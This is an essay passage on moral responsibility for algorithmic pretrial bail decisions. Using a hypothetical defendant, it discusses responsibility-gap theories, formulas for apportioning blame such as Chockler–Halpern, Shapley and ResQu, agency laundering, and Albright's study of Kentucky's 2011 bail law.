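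Matthias himself wrote that the programmer is always responsible for errors in a traditional program. That is too harsh on the PSA's programmers, because an officer can enter a wrong answer, and a man with a correct score of 1 can commit a crime even if nobody made a mistake. COMPAS is different because its maker could close much of the responsibility gap by publishing the weights.

Knowledge and control still belong to different people. In Tobin's case, the programmer knew about the overnight delay but had never heard of Tobin, and the officer who knew about Tobin didn't know about the delay. The judge could have released him but didn't know about the dismissal. The county could have brought knowledge and control together cheaply by printing on each form the time the court last sent its records.

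Blame then depends on what the county knew. If officials had heard about the delay and ignored it, they are to blame. But they may have looked into it, found that it affected one defendant in 5,000, and spent the money on another public defender instead. If that choice was justified, nobody deserves blame for Tobin's detention, but the county would still have to explain its choice to him, and the court would have to correct the bail order as soon as anyone noticed the error.

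### What a learning tool would change

Matthias's argument is stronger when applied to a tool that keeps learning. Such a tool might estimate each group's risk every month from a new batch of 50 released defendants, and recommend jail if more than 20% of them were arrested again. The true rate in Tobin's group is 15%, but in any one month there is about a 12% chance that 11 or more of the 50 will have been arrested, which would put the estimate at 22% or higher. Over a year, the chance of this happening at least once is about 78%. When it does, judges who follow the tool will start jailing the whole group, leaving few new releases that could be used to correct the estimate.

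Anyone who understood the design could have predicted that this would happen to some group before long, though nobody could have predicted that it would be Tobin's group in March. They could have required larger batches or a person's approval for each change. The developers therefore can't excuse themselves by saying that the tool taught itself. There would be a real gap in blame only if no reasonable amount of testing could have revealed the error, which may well be true of some errors that opaque models produce.

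A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce new text, raises a different problem because nobody can list in advance what it will write about a defendant, even if its maker stops it from learning once it is in use. Suppose a county uses one to summarise files, and it describes Tobin's single missed court date as a pattern of disregard for court orders. The judge, short of time, repeats the phrase when she sets bail.

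Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, uses the term "unowned judgment" for cases where AI shapes a decision that no person or institution is prepared to stand behind. Ye's main example is scientific peer review. One reviewer uses a model to polish the wording of his own criticisms, while another submits criticisms that a model wrote and that he could not defend. If a journal asked whether they had used AI, both would answer yes, and the journal would not learn which of them could defend his criticisms. Ye proposes that institutions instead identify the judgments that a person must be able to explain, endorse and correct. In an Illinois detention hearing, an obvious candidate is the finding that no set of release conditions can contain the risk.

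Ye's short paper argues from two illustrative cases and does not test whether such checkpoints work. The mid-Atlantic study gives some reason for doubt, because most judges there had the final say and used it badly. But a checkpoint would at least give Tobin's lawyer somebody to question, and a judge who expected questions might look for the pattern in the file before repeating the phrase.

### Doubts about the gap

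Several philosophers think there is no responsibility gap even with autonomous machines, or that one would not matter much. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that the case against autonomous weapons wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether the weapons do harm. A county has similar control over false charges because it decides how often officers check the records and how old the data may be, even though it doesn't single out Tobin.

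In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard argues that no such gap exists, so he disagrees both with pessimists who want to halt these systems and with optimists who hope to bridge the gap. He thinks our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to take in new technology. But that flexibility can also allow us to blame a judge who had no way of knowing about the error, so it does not by itself make the blame fair.

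Peter Königs has asked why a responsibility gap would be a problem. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that when a bridge collapses although its engineers took every reasonable precaution, we accept that nobody is to blame. They argue that we could accept the same for AI if its makers had reduced the risk as far as they could, both overall and for each person exposed to it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what counts as a reasonable precaution for AI.

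That reply is weaker for the PSA, which has published standards for training, testing and local validation. But bail also differs from bridges in who bears the risk. The people at risk from a bridge collapse are mostly those who want to cross, whereas a defendant with a falsely high score goes to jail mainly to protect other people. He therefore has a stronger claim to an explanation and to compensation, even if everyone followed the standards.

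Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that there is too much responsibility rather than too little. He proposes that people must answer for a harm if they helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. He starts from Williams's example of a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The child's parents may ask the driver what happened, and he would disrespect them by saying it had nothing to do with him. By this test, the officer, the programmer, the officials who approved the overnight updates and the judge all have to answer to Tobin.

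Shoemaker denies that the faultless driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect his judgment. Kiener admits that his argument is not conclusive. The disagreement matters less in a bail court, where the harm comes from a decision a judge made for reasons.

Kiener thinks that having many responsible people creates its own dilemma, since it is impractical to question all of them and unfair to pick out a few. That could be a serious obstacle after a self-driving car crash, where the car may have dozens of suppliers. Tobin's case involves only a few people, so his lawyer can start with the judge, who will point to the form, and then question the officer, who will point to the database.

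Kiener also suggests that if everyone reliably answered when questioned, we might need blame only where the answers revealed a fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who expect to escape blame will take less care. But officials still have a reason to be careful if an inquiry always questions them and sometimes finds fault.

### Can someone take the responsibility?

If nobody is responsible, perhaps someone can accept responsibility voluntarily. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility. A person of high enough standing agrees in advance to accept responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even if only that agreement connects the person to the harm. In a bail system, the head of the county government might sign an agreement to accept responsibility for every wrong score.

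Kiener, following David Enoch, has argued that suitably placed people can make themselves responsible for harm by declaring that they are. Critics object that a declaration cannot create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener can now answer that many people were already answerable before anyone spoke. A volunteer permits others to question her in particular, so they do not treat her unjustly by singling her out.

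In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, an essay for the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), Trystan Goetze bases responsibility on relationships rather than declarations. When a child breaks a neighbour's window, we expect the parents to apologise and put things right, though we don't blame them as if they had thrown the stone. Goetze calls this relationship moral entanglement, and thinks developers and users are entangled with their systems through their professional roles, so they should explain the systems' decisions, apologise for errors and fix them. If they can't explain how a system decides, they should replace it.

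None of this makes anyone deserve blame for the original harm. Suppose two counties have the same tool, checks and overnight delay, but the head of one has signed a promise to accept responsibility for every error. Both counties then jail someone in Tobin's position because of a false entry. The promise didn't cause the false entry, and it doesn't make the county head who signed it more careless or cruel than the other. It can commit her to bearing the consequences, but it doesn't make her guilty of the error, just as paying someone else's fine doesn't make a person guilty of the offence.

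However, she now owes Tobin an explanation and whatever compensation she promised, and she deserves blame if she ignores his letters. The promise may also give her a duty to find out about delays in the records, provided it comes with the power to do something about them. If it doesn't, she has only agreed to be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for delays she can't control.

People can also have responsibility forced on them. Danaher considers treating the managers of robotics companies like military commanders, who answer for their troops, but he warns of the case of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. After the Second World War, the United States executed Yamashita for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. Many people think he did not deserve this punishment. Announcing a rule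 in advance makes it fairer to require someone to pay, because she can insure herself or decline the job, but it doesn't show that she did wrong.

### Can the tool itself be responsible?

Corporations are the best precedent for holding something other than a human being responsible. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that an organisation can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can form judgments about right and wrong, and controls which option it takes. A company may meet these conditions through its board and procedures, even when no single member wanted the result. In 2021, List compared corporations with AI systems and tentatively argued that an AI system could meet similar conditions. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they functioned as moral agents or somebody else had agreed to accept liability.

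The PSA meets none of the conditions. It is a table of points, and it did not choose Tobin's bail. A system built on a language model is a less obvious case, because it could discuss the reasons for and against releasing him and even write him an apology.

Sparrow thinks this would not be enough. On his view, something can be responsible only if it is a fitting target for punishment, and only something that can suffer in a way that moves us can be punished. A court could dock a robot's wages or shut it down, but that would count as punishment only if we would feel we had wronged the robot on discovering that it was innocent. We would owe moral concern to any machine that passed that test.

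The comparison with corporations suggests that the capacity to suffer may not be the right test of responsibility. A company feels nothing when it pays a fine, yet many people think companies can be guilty. Sparrow could reply that the company's managers and owners feel the fine, but Danaher observes that even this rarely satisfies the public, which wanted individual bankers to suffer after the 2008 financial crisis.

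A better test of whether the tool can be responsible is whether it can take in a criticism, recognise it as a reason and act differently because of it. A court would need to see that an objection the system accepted in Tobin's case changed how it treated the next defendant with one missed court date. A fluent apology from a language model would not be good evidence of this. The court would also need evidence that the reasons the system gave had produced its advice, and were not a plausible account written afterwards.

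Lechterman (2021) reports in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* that Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders hold that an AI system cannot be responsible for wrongdoing but can be accountable for it, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Deleting a faulty tool may protect future defendants, but it is more like recalling a car with bad brakes than censuring a wrongdoer, and it would not tell Tobin why he went to jail.

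The tool also could not compensate the person harmed, since it owns nothing. A legislature could require the tool, like a company, to carry insurance, but the county or the vendor would pay the premiums. The state can make them pay without deciding that the software is guilty.

### The judge and the tool as one agent

Another view is that the judge and the tool act together. The anthropologist F. Allan Hanson argued in 2009 that many actions come from combinations of people and things, and that the whole combination is responsible. Some of the bail evidence fits this view. In the mid-Atlantic city, the tool's recommendations influenced judges' decisions without determining them, so neither the judge nor the tool alone fully explains the decisions.

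But the PSA can influence a judge without being the judge's partner. People who act together usually share an aim and can hold each other to it, and the PSA has no aims. In Dane County, hearings went ahead without the PSA in about half the cases, but every hearing needed a judge. Sven Nyholm pays more attention to this difference in his account of human–machine collaboration. He accepts that automated cars and weapons may be limited agents, but he places responsibility with the people who start, supervise and can stop them.

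On Nyholm's view, Tobin's lawyer should put his questions to the judge and to the officials who chose the tool and keep it running. On Hanson's view, he could put them to the judge and the tool as a unit, but only the judge could reply. Treating the two as a single agent also leaves open how to divide the blame between her and the people behind the score.

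## Dividing responsibility among several contributors

In the first version of Tobin's case, the pretrial officer, the prosecutor and the judge could each have done something to keep him out of jail. His lawyer may want to know how responsible each of them was, and researchers have proposed formulas for calculating this. Before she uses one, she needs to decide whether the results should add up to 100%.

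### Is there a fixed amount to share out?

Compensation is limited to the loss. If Tobin lost $6,000 in wages, he should get $6,000 whether one person was at fault or five, and whatever the county pays reduces what anyone else owes. Many people think blame works the same way, so each additional culprit leaves a smaller share for the rest. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) make this an axiom called Efficiency, which requires the members' shares to add up to the blame the whole group deserves. Someone could defend the axiom as fair, since fully blaming three officials for one detention looks like punishing one wrong three times.

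Michael Zimmerman rejected this picture in 1985. He denied that responsibility is like a pie, with each person getting a smaller share when more people contribute. If two men shoot a third at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither is less responsible than if he had fired alone. Otherwise a murderer could halve his guilt by recruiting an accomplice, and a county could halve each official's blame for a bad grid by doubling the size of the committee. The worry about fairness also fades because we blame each official for a separate failure. The officer failed to read the record, and the prosecutor failed to check it.

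Blame may also be impossible to divide. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who compared some group wrongs to a stew. The flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so nobody can say how much of it is due to the carrots.

American injury law sets a fixed sum for compensation but doesn't divide responsibility for it at the start. Under joint and several liability, Friedenberg and Halpern explain, an injured person can recover the full amount from any one of the wrongdoers, who may then try to collect from the others. Each wrongdoer is therefore liable for the whole sum, though the victim is paid only once. Blame seems to overlap in a similar way, so Tobin's lawyer should expect the payments to add up to a fixed total, but not the shares of blame.

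### Complicity

If several people can each be fully responsible, something has to connect each of them to a decision that only the judge made. In *Complicity*, the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that this connection is intentional participation, which makes someone accountable for a wrong that others do "independently of the actual difference I make". *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a discussion of the book, uses the example of the airmen who firebombed Dresden. Each could say that just as many civilians would have died without him, but he still has a moral connection to their deaths that someone at home in Iowa lacks. By the same reasoning, an official who voted for a grid that jails harmless people can't excuse herself by saying that it would have passed without her vote.

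People who take part in a wrong often understate their role. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, discusses Kutz's example of Miriam, a pacifist whose university laboratory develops technology for the US Defense Department and who insists that she only works in the lab. Kutz thinks Miriam could not sincerely believe this, given what she does all day. Pauer-Studer replies that some people deceive themselves well enough to believe it, and would ask instead whether a person's description of her job makes sense given the institution's rules and aims. A pretrial officer who says that she only fills in forms would fail this test, because the forms exist to help judges decide whom to release.

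That shows the officer is involved in detentions, but many detentions are justified, and complicity requires a wrong. Suppose the county jails everyone who scores a 6 and has refused for years to check whether the score predicts anything locally. An officer who opposes this policy may say she never intended to further it. Lawson (2013) would extend Kutz's principle to people who knowingly participate in a collective harm, which would cover her if she knows what her forms lead to.

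Kutz's principle does not distinguish between the officer and the people who wrote the policy, but Lepora and Goodin (2017) offer a way to do so in *On complicity and compromise*. They hold that people who carry out a wrong together are co-principals, each fully responsible for it. An accomplice contributes secondarily to someone else's wrong and can be complicit to a greater or lesser degree. The officials who agreed on the county's policy are co-principals in adopting it, while the officer is at most an accomplice.

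*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, gives their formula for an accomplice's blame:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R stands for how voluntarily and knowingly the person acted, B for how bad the main wrong was, C for how much the person contributed, and S for how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery, but she doesn't act voluntarily, so R is zero and so is her blame. A vendor that knowingly sells a county an untested tool doesn't want harmless people jailed, so S is zero, but it still gets some blame from the first half of the formula. The formula doesn't include anyone else's blame, so several accomplices can all score highly.

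The formula is more useful as a checklist than as a calculation, because nobody has a scale for badness or shared purpose. Taken literally, it would also imply that someone who shared the purpose but contributed nothing is to blame, even though Lepora and Goodin say complicity requires a contribution.

### How close each contributor was to being decisive

Computer scientists have tried to measure the difference that Kutz set aside. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a contributor's degree of responsibility as

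1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to change before the outcome depended on that contributor. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of her voters could have reversed the result, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. When she wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. Someone who was not a cause at all gets 0.

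A county might release people at booking if they have a low score and the prosecutor doesn't object. Suppose an officer leaves a jail sentence off a man's form, as happened with Mims, and his score comes out falsely low. The prosecutor doesn't object, and the man is released and robs a shop. Either official could have prevented the release alone, so k is 0 for both and each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

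The county next door jails anyone who has a high score or whose release the prosecutor opposes. Tobin has a falsely high score and the prosecutor also objects. Correcting the score would not have freed him, because the objection alone was enough to jail him. The officer's error would have been decisive if the prosecutor had not objected. That is one change, so k is 1 and her degree of responsibility is 1/2. The prosecutor's degree is 1/2 for the same reason.

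This is useful to a county that wants to prevent the next mistake, because it shows that repairing the database alone would not have helped Tobin. It is a doubtful measure of blame, because it gives the officer and the prosecutor the excuse that the other one would have done it anyway, which Zimmerman's two gunmen should not have. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge a standard legal principle that one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the injury. One could even argue that the results should be reversed, since the false score was enough by itself to jail Tobin, but it took both a low score and the prosecutor's silence to release the robber. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure.

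They have a separate measure of blame, which takes account of what a person believed before acting:

degree of blame = sum of (probability of each situation × degree of responsibility in it)

In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. That marksman's degree of responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0. But if each thinks there is a one in ten chance that he has the live bullet, each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10.

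Suppose a pretrial officer copies "pending charge: yes" from the database, thinking there is a 5% chance that the entry is out of date. If it is, the defendant will go to jail because of it, and the officer's degree of responsibility will be 1. Her degree of blame is therefore 0.05 × 1, or 0.05. If a memo on her desk showed that one entry in five was out of date, we can instead use the probability she should have had, and her degree of blame rises to 0.20. Chockler and Halpern allow both versions and leave the choice to a court.

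### The Shapley value

Measures that assess each person's responsibility separately can fail when many people do the same thing. Friedenberg and Halpern describe 100 fishermen who share a lake in which the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. All 100 overfish, each expecting the others to ruin the lake anyway. Ninety others would have had to hold back before any one fisherman's choice mattered, so Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each a degree of responsibility of only 1/91. Yet the fishermen as a group are clearly to blame if they could easily have agreed on a limit.

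Friedenberg and Halpern therefore measure the blame of groups first. For a group S, they calculate

v(S) = d × (N − c) / N

where d is how much the group could have reduced the probability of the harm by coordinating, c is the extra cost of doing so, and N determines how much weight cost has as an excuse. If a phone call between the officer and the prosecutor would have kept Tobin out of jail, c is tiny and their joint blame is close to 1. If they had no practical way to compare records, it is close to 0.

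To divide the group's blame, Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to share out the gains from cooperation. We imagine the contributors joining an effort to prevent the harm one at a time, in every possible order. Each person's share is the average amount that he or she adds on joining:

share of person j = sum of [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without j)]

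The sum runs over every group S that includes j, s is the number of people in S, and n is the total number of contributors.

If we ignore costs, either official alone could have prevented the robber's release. When we add the officials one at a time, the first makes all the difference and the second makes none, so averaging over the two possible orders gives each half the responsibility. Only both officials together could have prevented Tobin's detention. In that case, the second official added makes all the difference, and each again gets half.

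The two measures differ more once a judge is involved. Suppose Tobin's detention was not automatic, and the judge followed the county's rule out of habit but could have refused. She could have prevented the detention by herself, and so could the officer and the prosecutor together. If the three joined the effort to prevent it one at a time, the judge would make the difference in four of the six possible orders.

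| Outcome | Contributor | Chockler and Halpern | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release that needs a low score and no objection | Officer | 1 | 1/2 |
| | Prosecutor | 1 | 1/2 |
| Automatic detention for a high score or an objection | Officer | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| | Prosecutor | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The same detention, with a judge who could refuse | Judge | 1 | 2/3 |
| | Officer | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| | Prosecutor | 1/2 | 1/6 |

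The Shapley shares always add up to the blame of the whole group, so the officer's share falls from 1/2 to 1/6 when the judge is added, even though her mistake is the same. That makes the shares hard to accept as a judgment of the officer, and they make more sense as a way of splitting a bill.

The Shapley value does have a technical advantage over Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out that their degree depends only on the quickest way for a person to become decisive. When adapted to groups, it can give the same degree to someone who belongs to two decisive pairs as to someone who belongs to one, whereas the Shapley value counts every group.

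The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only rule that makes the shares add up to the total (Efficiency), treats people alike whatever their names, and never lowers a person's share when he or she contributes more to every group. Other rules are possible if some of the blame can remain unassigned. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) proposes one called average participation, which splits each possible group's amount equally among the members who matter, then averages over all the groups. For the robber's release it gives each official 1/2, like the Shapley value. For Tobin's automatic detention it gives each only 1/6 and leaves two thirds of the blame unassigned, because neither official could have prevented it alone. A rule like this avoids blaming people too much, but it would also let two careless officials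 each take less blame because the other was careless too.

### How much the judge adds to the recommendation

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, criticise the 1/(k + 1) formula because it looks back at a single event whose facts are all known. They want to estimate in advance, over many decisions, how much a person contributes when working with a machine. When the person has the final word, their measure is

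responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

X is the judge's decision and Y is the algorithm's recommendation. H(X) is the entropy of her decisions, a measure of how hard they are to predict, and H(X | Y) is the entropy that remains once we know the recommendation. Dividing H(X | Y) by H(X) gives the share of uncertainty about her decisions that the recommendation leaves unexplained. A judge who always follows the recommendation scores 0, and one whose decisions have no connection to it scores 1.

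Suppose a tool recommends jail for half of all defendants, and a judge departs from its advice in 10% of cases of each kind. She also jails half of the defendants, so H(X) is 1 bit. The remaining entropy is

−0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47

Her score is therefore about 0.47, even though she follows the recommendation nine times out of ten. Her occasional overrides raise it a lot because they are hard to predict.

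Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a weapon that identifies targets but lets a human operator decide whether to fire. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's score fell below 20%. They warn that such an operator may become a moral crumple zone. Their calculation assumes a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the machine is, and bail judges don't fit that description. They also found that an operator who weighs the possible errors differently from the designers will rely on the machine less, even if it is better at spotting targets. A judge who thinks the county's cutoff is too strict would likewise rely on the algorithm less, which would raise her score.

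The measure can't distinguish a reasoned override from a random one. A judge who overrides the tool at random 10% of the time also scores 0.47. A judge who does the opposite of every recommendation scores 0, because her decisions are perfectly predictable. So does a judge who studies every file for an hour and happens to agree with the tool each time. Based on their override rates, the judges in the mid-Atlantic city collectively score about 0.90, although most of them predicted misconduct worse than the tool did.

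In Dane County's experiment, the county withheld the grid's recommendation from the judge in some cases, so it cannot have influenced those decisions. The bail rates from those cases still give a score of about 0.92 instead of 1, because the judge considered some of the same facts that the grid uses. When the judge saw the recommendation, the score fell to about 0.83. The drop of 0.09 is a better guide to the tool's influence than either score, but a court can calculate the drop only if it sometimes withholds the recommendation.

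### Duties and faults

None of these formulas accounts for what a person's job required. Suppose a bailiff had been in the room when the court dismissed Tobin's old charge, and Tobin would have been released if the bailiff had mentioned the dismissal at the hearing. Chockler and Halpern's formula would give the bailiff's silence a degree of 1. But nobody had asked him to check the report, and he may not have been listening when the charge was dismissed. Checking the report was the pretrial officer's job, so her failure to do it is a much better reason for blame than his silence.

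The formulas also don't measure how careful each person was. In the case of the robber's release, the prosecutor and the officer get equal numbers even if the prosecutor spent an hour on the file and found no ground for an objection, while the officer skipped a page of the rap sheet. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and the other actions a person could have taken, and Friedenberg and Halpern left legal norms for later work.

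More detail about causes might not solve this. Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, argues that the leading theories of causation cannot capture the causal differences that matter when we judge people. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999. Their own formula treats the two alike, though most people would hold the first more responsible.

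Tobin's lawyer should therefore start by finding out what each official had a duty to do and whether they did it. The formulas can then help with the narrower question of whether Tobin would have stayed out of jail if an official had done that duty. If the officer was careless, the officer is still to blame for that, even if the prosecutor's objection would have put Tobin in jail anyway.

### Tracing who contributed what

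To use any of these measures, someone must already know who did what. This is fairly easy to record for the PSA, because a county can log who entered each of the nine answers and when. It is much harder if a judge drafts an order in conversation with a language model.

Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, built a program called CoTrace to analyze conversations between a user and an AI. A language model breaks the conversation into goals, and each goal into small requirements for the finished work. It then identifies who introduced each requirement and which earlier remarks prompted it. If a question from the AI leads the user to add a requirement, CoTrace counts the question as indirect influence.

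In 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning, the AI supplied only 11–26% of the contribution to shaping goals. It had a larger part in setting detailed requirements, and people did not always notice this. Ten volunteers planned a trip with an AI model and rated their own contribution before and after seeing CoTrace's analysis. Their ratings of their own part in carrying out the work fell by an average of 1.8 points on a five-point scale, though Kim and colleagues acknowledge that seeing numbers on the screen may have caused some of the drop. A judge could similarly decide to detain a man, ask a model to write up the order, and not notice that it had added a finding that no release conditions would be enough.

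Two graduate students also used CoTrace to review how students had used AI in an assignment. They saw the same trace for one student and found broadly similar patterns, but one reviewer gave the work 0 and the other 100. They disagreed about what the student was allowed to do, or how much it mattered, which no trace could show. Kim and colleagues say that their scores are estimates, not true measures of responsibility, and that people should make the final judgment.

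*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) is more optimistic about calculating responsibility, although it argues that this is impossible at present because nobody keeps the necessary records. A responsible system would have to measure each component's causal contribution, base responsibility on verified records of what happened and what each party knew, and produce those records early enough for someone to intervene. Better records would help Tobin, especially if they showed what the officer had in front of her, but they would not settle whether she should have checked further.

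Ye objects that a trace can show that an AI shaped a judgment, but the duties and norms of the setting determine whether it was legitimate to rely on the AI and who must answer for the harm. Ye also warns that workers who expect a trace to count against them may switch to private tools that keep no logs. A court that wants accurate records should therefore tell its staff which uses of AI are acceptable before it starts collecting traces.

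Records are also of little use to people who cannot see them. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) propose that a system is transparent to a person only to the extent that it contains the information needed to answer that person's legitimate questions and the person can get that information. They tested the idea on a recruitment tool that a municipality was preparing to adopt. Some of the information belonged to the tool's provider and some to the municipality. A defendant with a high COMPAS score faces the same division, because the county knows his answers and the company knows the weights. Even with the PSA, Tobin's lawyer needs the court's logs to learn whose mistake put the pending charge on Tobin's form, and a judge may have to order the county to hand them over.

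## Checking whether the tool is being used to avoid blame

Tobin's lawyer can learn from the court's logs who entered the pending charge, but not why the judge mentioned the score when she sent Tobin to jail. She may have relied on it, or she may have been worried about a newspaper campaign against judges who release thieves and cited the score of 5 because it was easier to defend.

### Agency laundering

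Criminals launder money by mixing it with a legitimate business's income to hide where it came from. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, argue that people can hide their responsibility for a decision in a similar way. They imagine the chair of a university department who wants to abolish a subject without facing the colleagues who teach it. The chair has the authority to do this alone, but instead appoints a committee whose members are certain to vote against the subject. When the colleagues complain, the chair replies that the committee decided.

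The definition has five conditions. In the right-hand column, a judge wants to keep Tobin in jail mainly because of the newspaper.

| Condition | The chair | The judge |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is morally responsible for an area of decisions | Runs the curriculum | Decides who waits for trial in jail |
| That person gives a causal role to another person, thing or process | Hands the question to a committee | Lets the score count in her decision |
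| The person credits it with qualities such as neutrality or reliability | Implies that the committee will weigh the evidence fairly | Calls the score objective |
| This hides how far the person caused the result | Nobody sees that the chair picked the members for their votes | Nobody sees that the newspaper tipped the balance |
| The person therefore fails to account properly for what happened | Colleagues can only ask about the committee | Tobin's lawyer can only argue about the score |

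The main wrong lies in the last condition. Rubel et al. think that being responsible means being open to others' demands for reasons, and laundering misdirects those demands. Laundering can be wrong even if the decision was right, because the chair's colleagues had a claim to hear the chair's reasons even if the subject deserved to go.

Delegating a decision isn't laundering by itself. A different chair might also foresee how the committee will vote, but appoint it because they believe departments should govern themselves. That chair can truthfully answer complaints by explaining why they left the decision to the committee. Rubel and colleagues also don't count merely blaming the computer as laundering; they regard it as a plain denial of responsibility.

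A launderer meets the conditions for blame but hides it, sometimes by claiming that there is a responsibility gap, in which nobody meets those conditions. Suppose county officials knew for a year that dismissed charges reached the pretrial office a day late. If they told Tobin that nobody could have foreseen the error in such a complicated system, they would be laundering their failure to fix the delay.

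### Does a judge who cites a score launder her agency?

If Tobin's judge jailed him because of his score of 5 and says so, she isn't laundering. She may have decided badly, since the grid recommended monitored release for that score, but his lawyer knows which reason to challenge. If the score influenced her but the newspaper was decisive, and she mentions only the score, she meets all five conditions. If she cites the score but it didn't influence her at all, she doesn't meet the second condition and has simply lied about her reasons. The difference between these last two cases matters little to Tobin, because he can't challenge the real reason in either.

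Rubel and colleagues apply their definition to a Wisconsin case, *Loomis*, in which a judge mentioned a defendant's COMPAS scores when sentencing him. They conclude that this was not laundering, because the judge also cited the man's conduct and his record under supervision, and the state's supreme court ruled that independent factors must support any use of the scores. If the judge had thought the case through but written only that he agreed with COMPAS, they would call that laundering.

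The supreme court's rule helps, but a judge can comply with it by listing other factors that played no part in her decision. Rubel and colleagues acknowledge that the *Loomis* judge may have made up his independent reasons afterwards. If he did, he was hiding COMPAS's influence on the decision rather than his own.

Officials, too, can use a tool to avoid blame for their decisions. Houston schools dismissed teachers based on scores from a statistical program called EVAAS, and defended the program as a reliable measure of students' progress. That defense didn't answer the teachers' complaint, because students' progress is a poor measure of how good a teacher is. County officials would be avoiding the question in a similar way if they defended a detention cutoff by citing the tool's accuracy, because accurate scores can't show how much risk justifies jail.

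Rubel and colleagues leave open whether someone can launder without intending to. A judge may sincerely believe she based her decision on the score when she actually based it on the newspaper. She seems less blameworthy than a judge who hides her reasons on purpose, but Tobin's lawyer still needs to find out what her actual reasons were.

### How Kentucky separated scores from recommendations

It is hard to prove why a judge made a particular decision. A change in the law let Albright study how Kentucky's judges behaved once they could share the blame for a release.

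In the spring of 2011, pretrial officers there scored each defendant from 0 to 24 points using twelve questions. Within a day of booking, an officer phoned a judge, who decided in a few minutes whether to require money bail. The officer could tell the judge whether the risk was low (0–5 points), moderate (6–13) or high (14 or more), but didn't give the number. On 8 June, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could override this by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". The law didn't change how officers calculated the scores and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

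Legislators had set a much more lenient standard than judges were applying. About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only about a third without money bail. To match their existing practice, the law would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4.

Albright compares two theories of how such a recommendation might work. It might give judges better information about the risk. But Kentucky's judges could already learn the risk level, and the recommendation followed directly from it, so on this theory it should have changed nothing. Alternatively, it might make mistakes cheaper, because a judge who followed the law can share the blame if a release goes wrong. In the model that Albright uses to compare the theories, a judge considers only the damage to her reputation:

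expected cost of money bail = chance that he stays in jail × cost of jailing him

expected cost of release = chance of misconduct × cost of misconduct

Suppose half of the people given money bail can't pay it, and the judge gets 2 units of criticism for each person jailed. Setting money bail then brings her 1 unit of criticism on average. If a man has a 12% risk of misconduct, which would bring her 10 units, releasing him brings an average of 1.2, so she sets money bail. If the new law lowers the criticism for misconduct to 6 units, releasing him brings an average of 0.72, so she lets him go even though she still thinks his risk is 12%.

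### What happened after the law

Albright studied about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, using high-risk defendants as a comparison group because the law made no recommendation for them. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to that group, an increase of about 50% from the earlier rate of 31%.

Not all of this was necessarily due to the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. To separate the two effects, Albright looked at people on either side of each cutoff:

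| Cutoff | What changes there | Gap in release rates before the law | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 13 and 14 points | Risk level and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| Between 5 and 6 points | Risk level only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

At the upper cutoff, the gap grew by 6.2 points. At the lower cutoff, the gap before the law was already about 80% as large as the gap after it, which suggests that judges had been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright attributes 4.6 to 6.2 points to the recommendation itself. Judges released only 16% of people just above the upper cutoff without money bail, so the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% for these marginal cases. The figures from before the law are less certain because they cover less than three months.

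Another test looked at people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors at all. A judge doesn't need a tool to see that such a person is low-risk. Yet the share released without money bail rose about 15 percentage points, from 66%. This is hard to explain if recommendations only give judges better information about risk.

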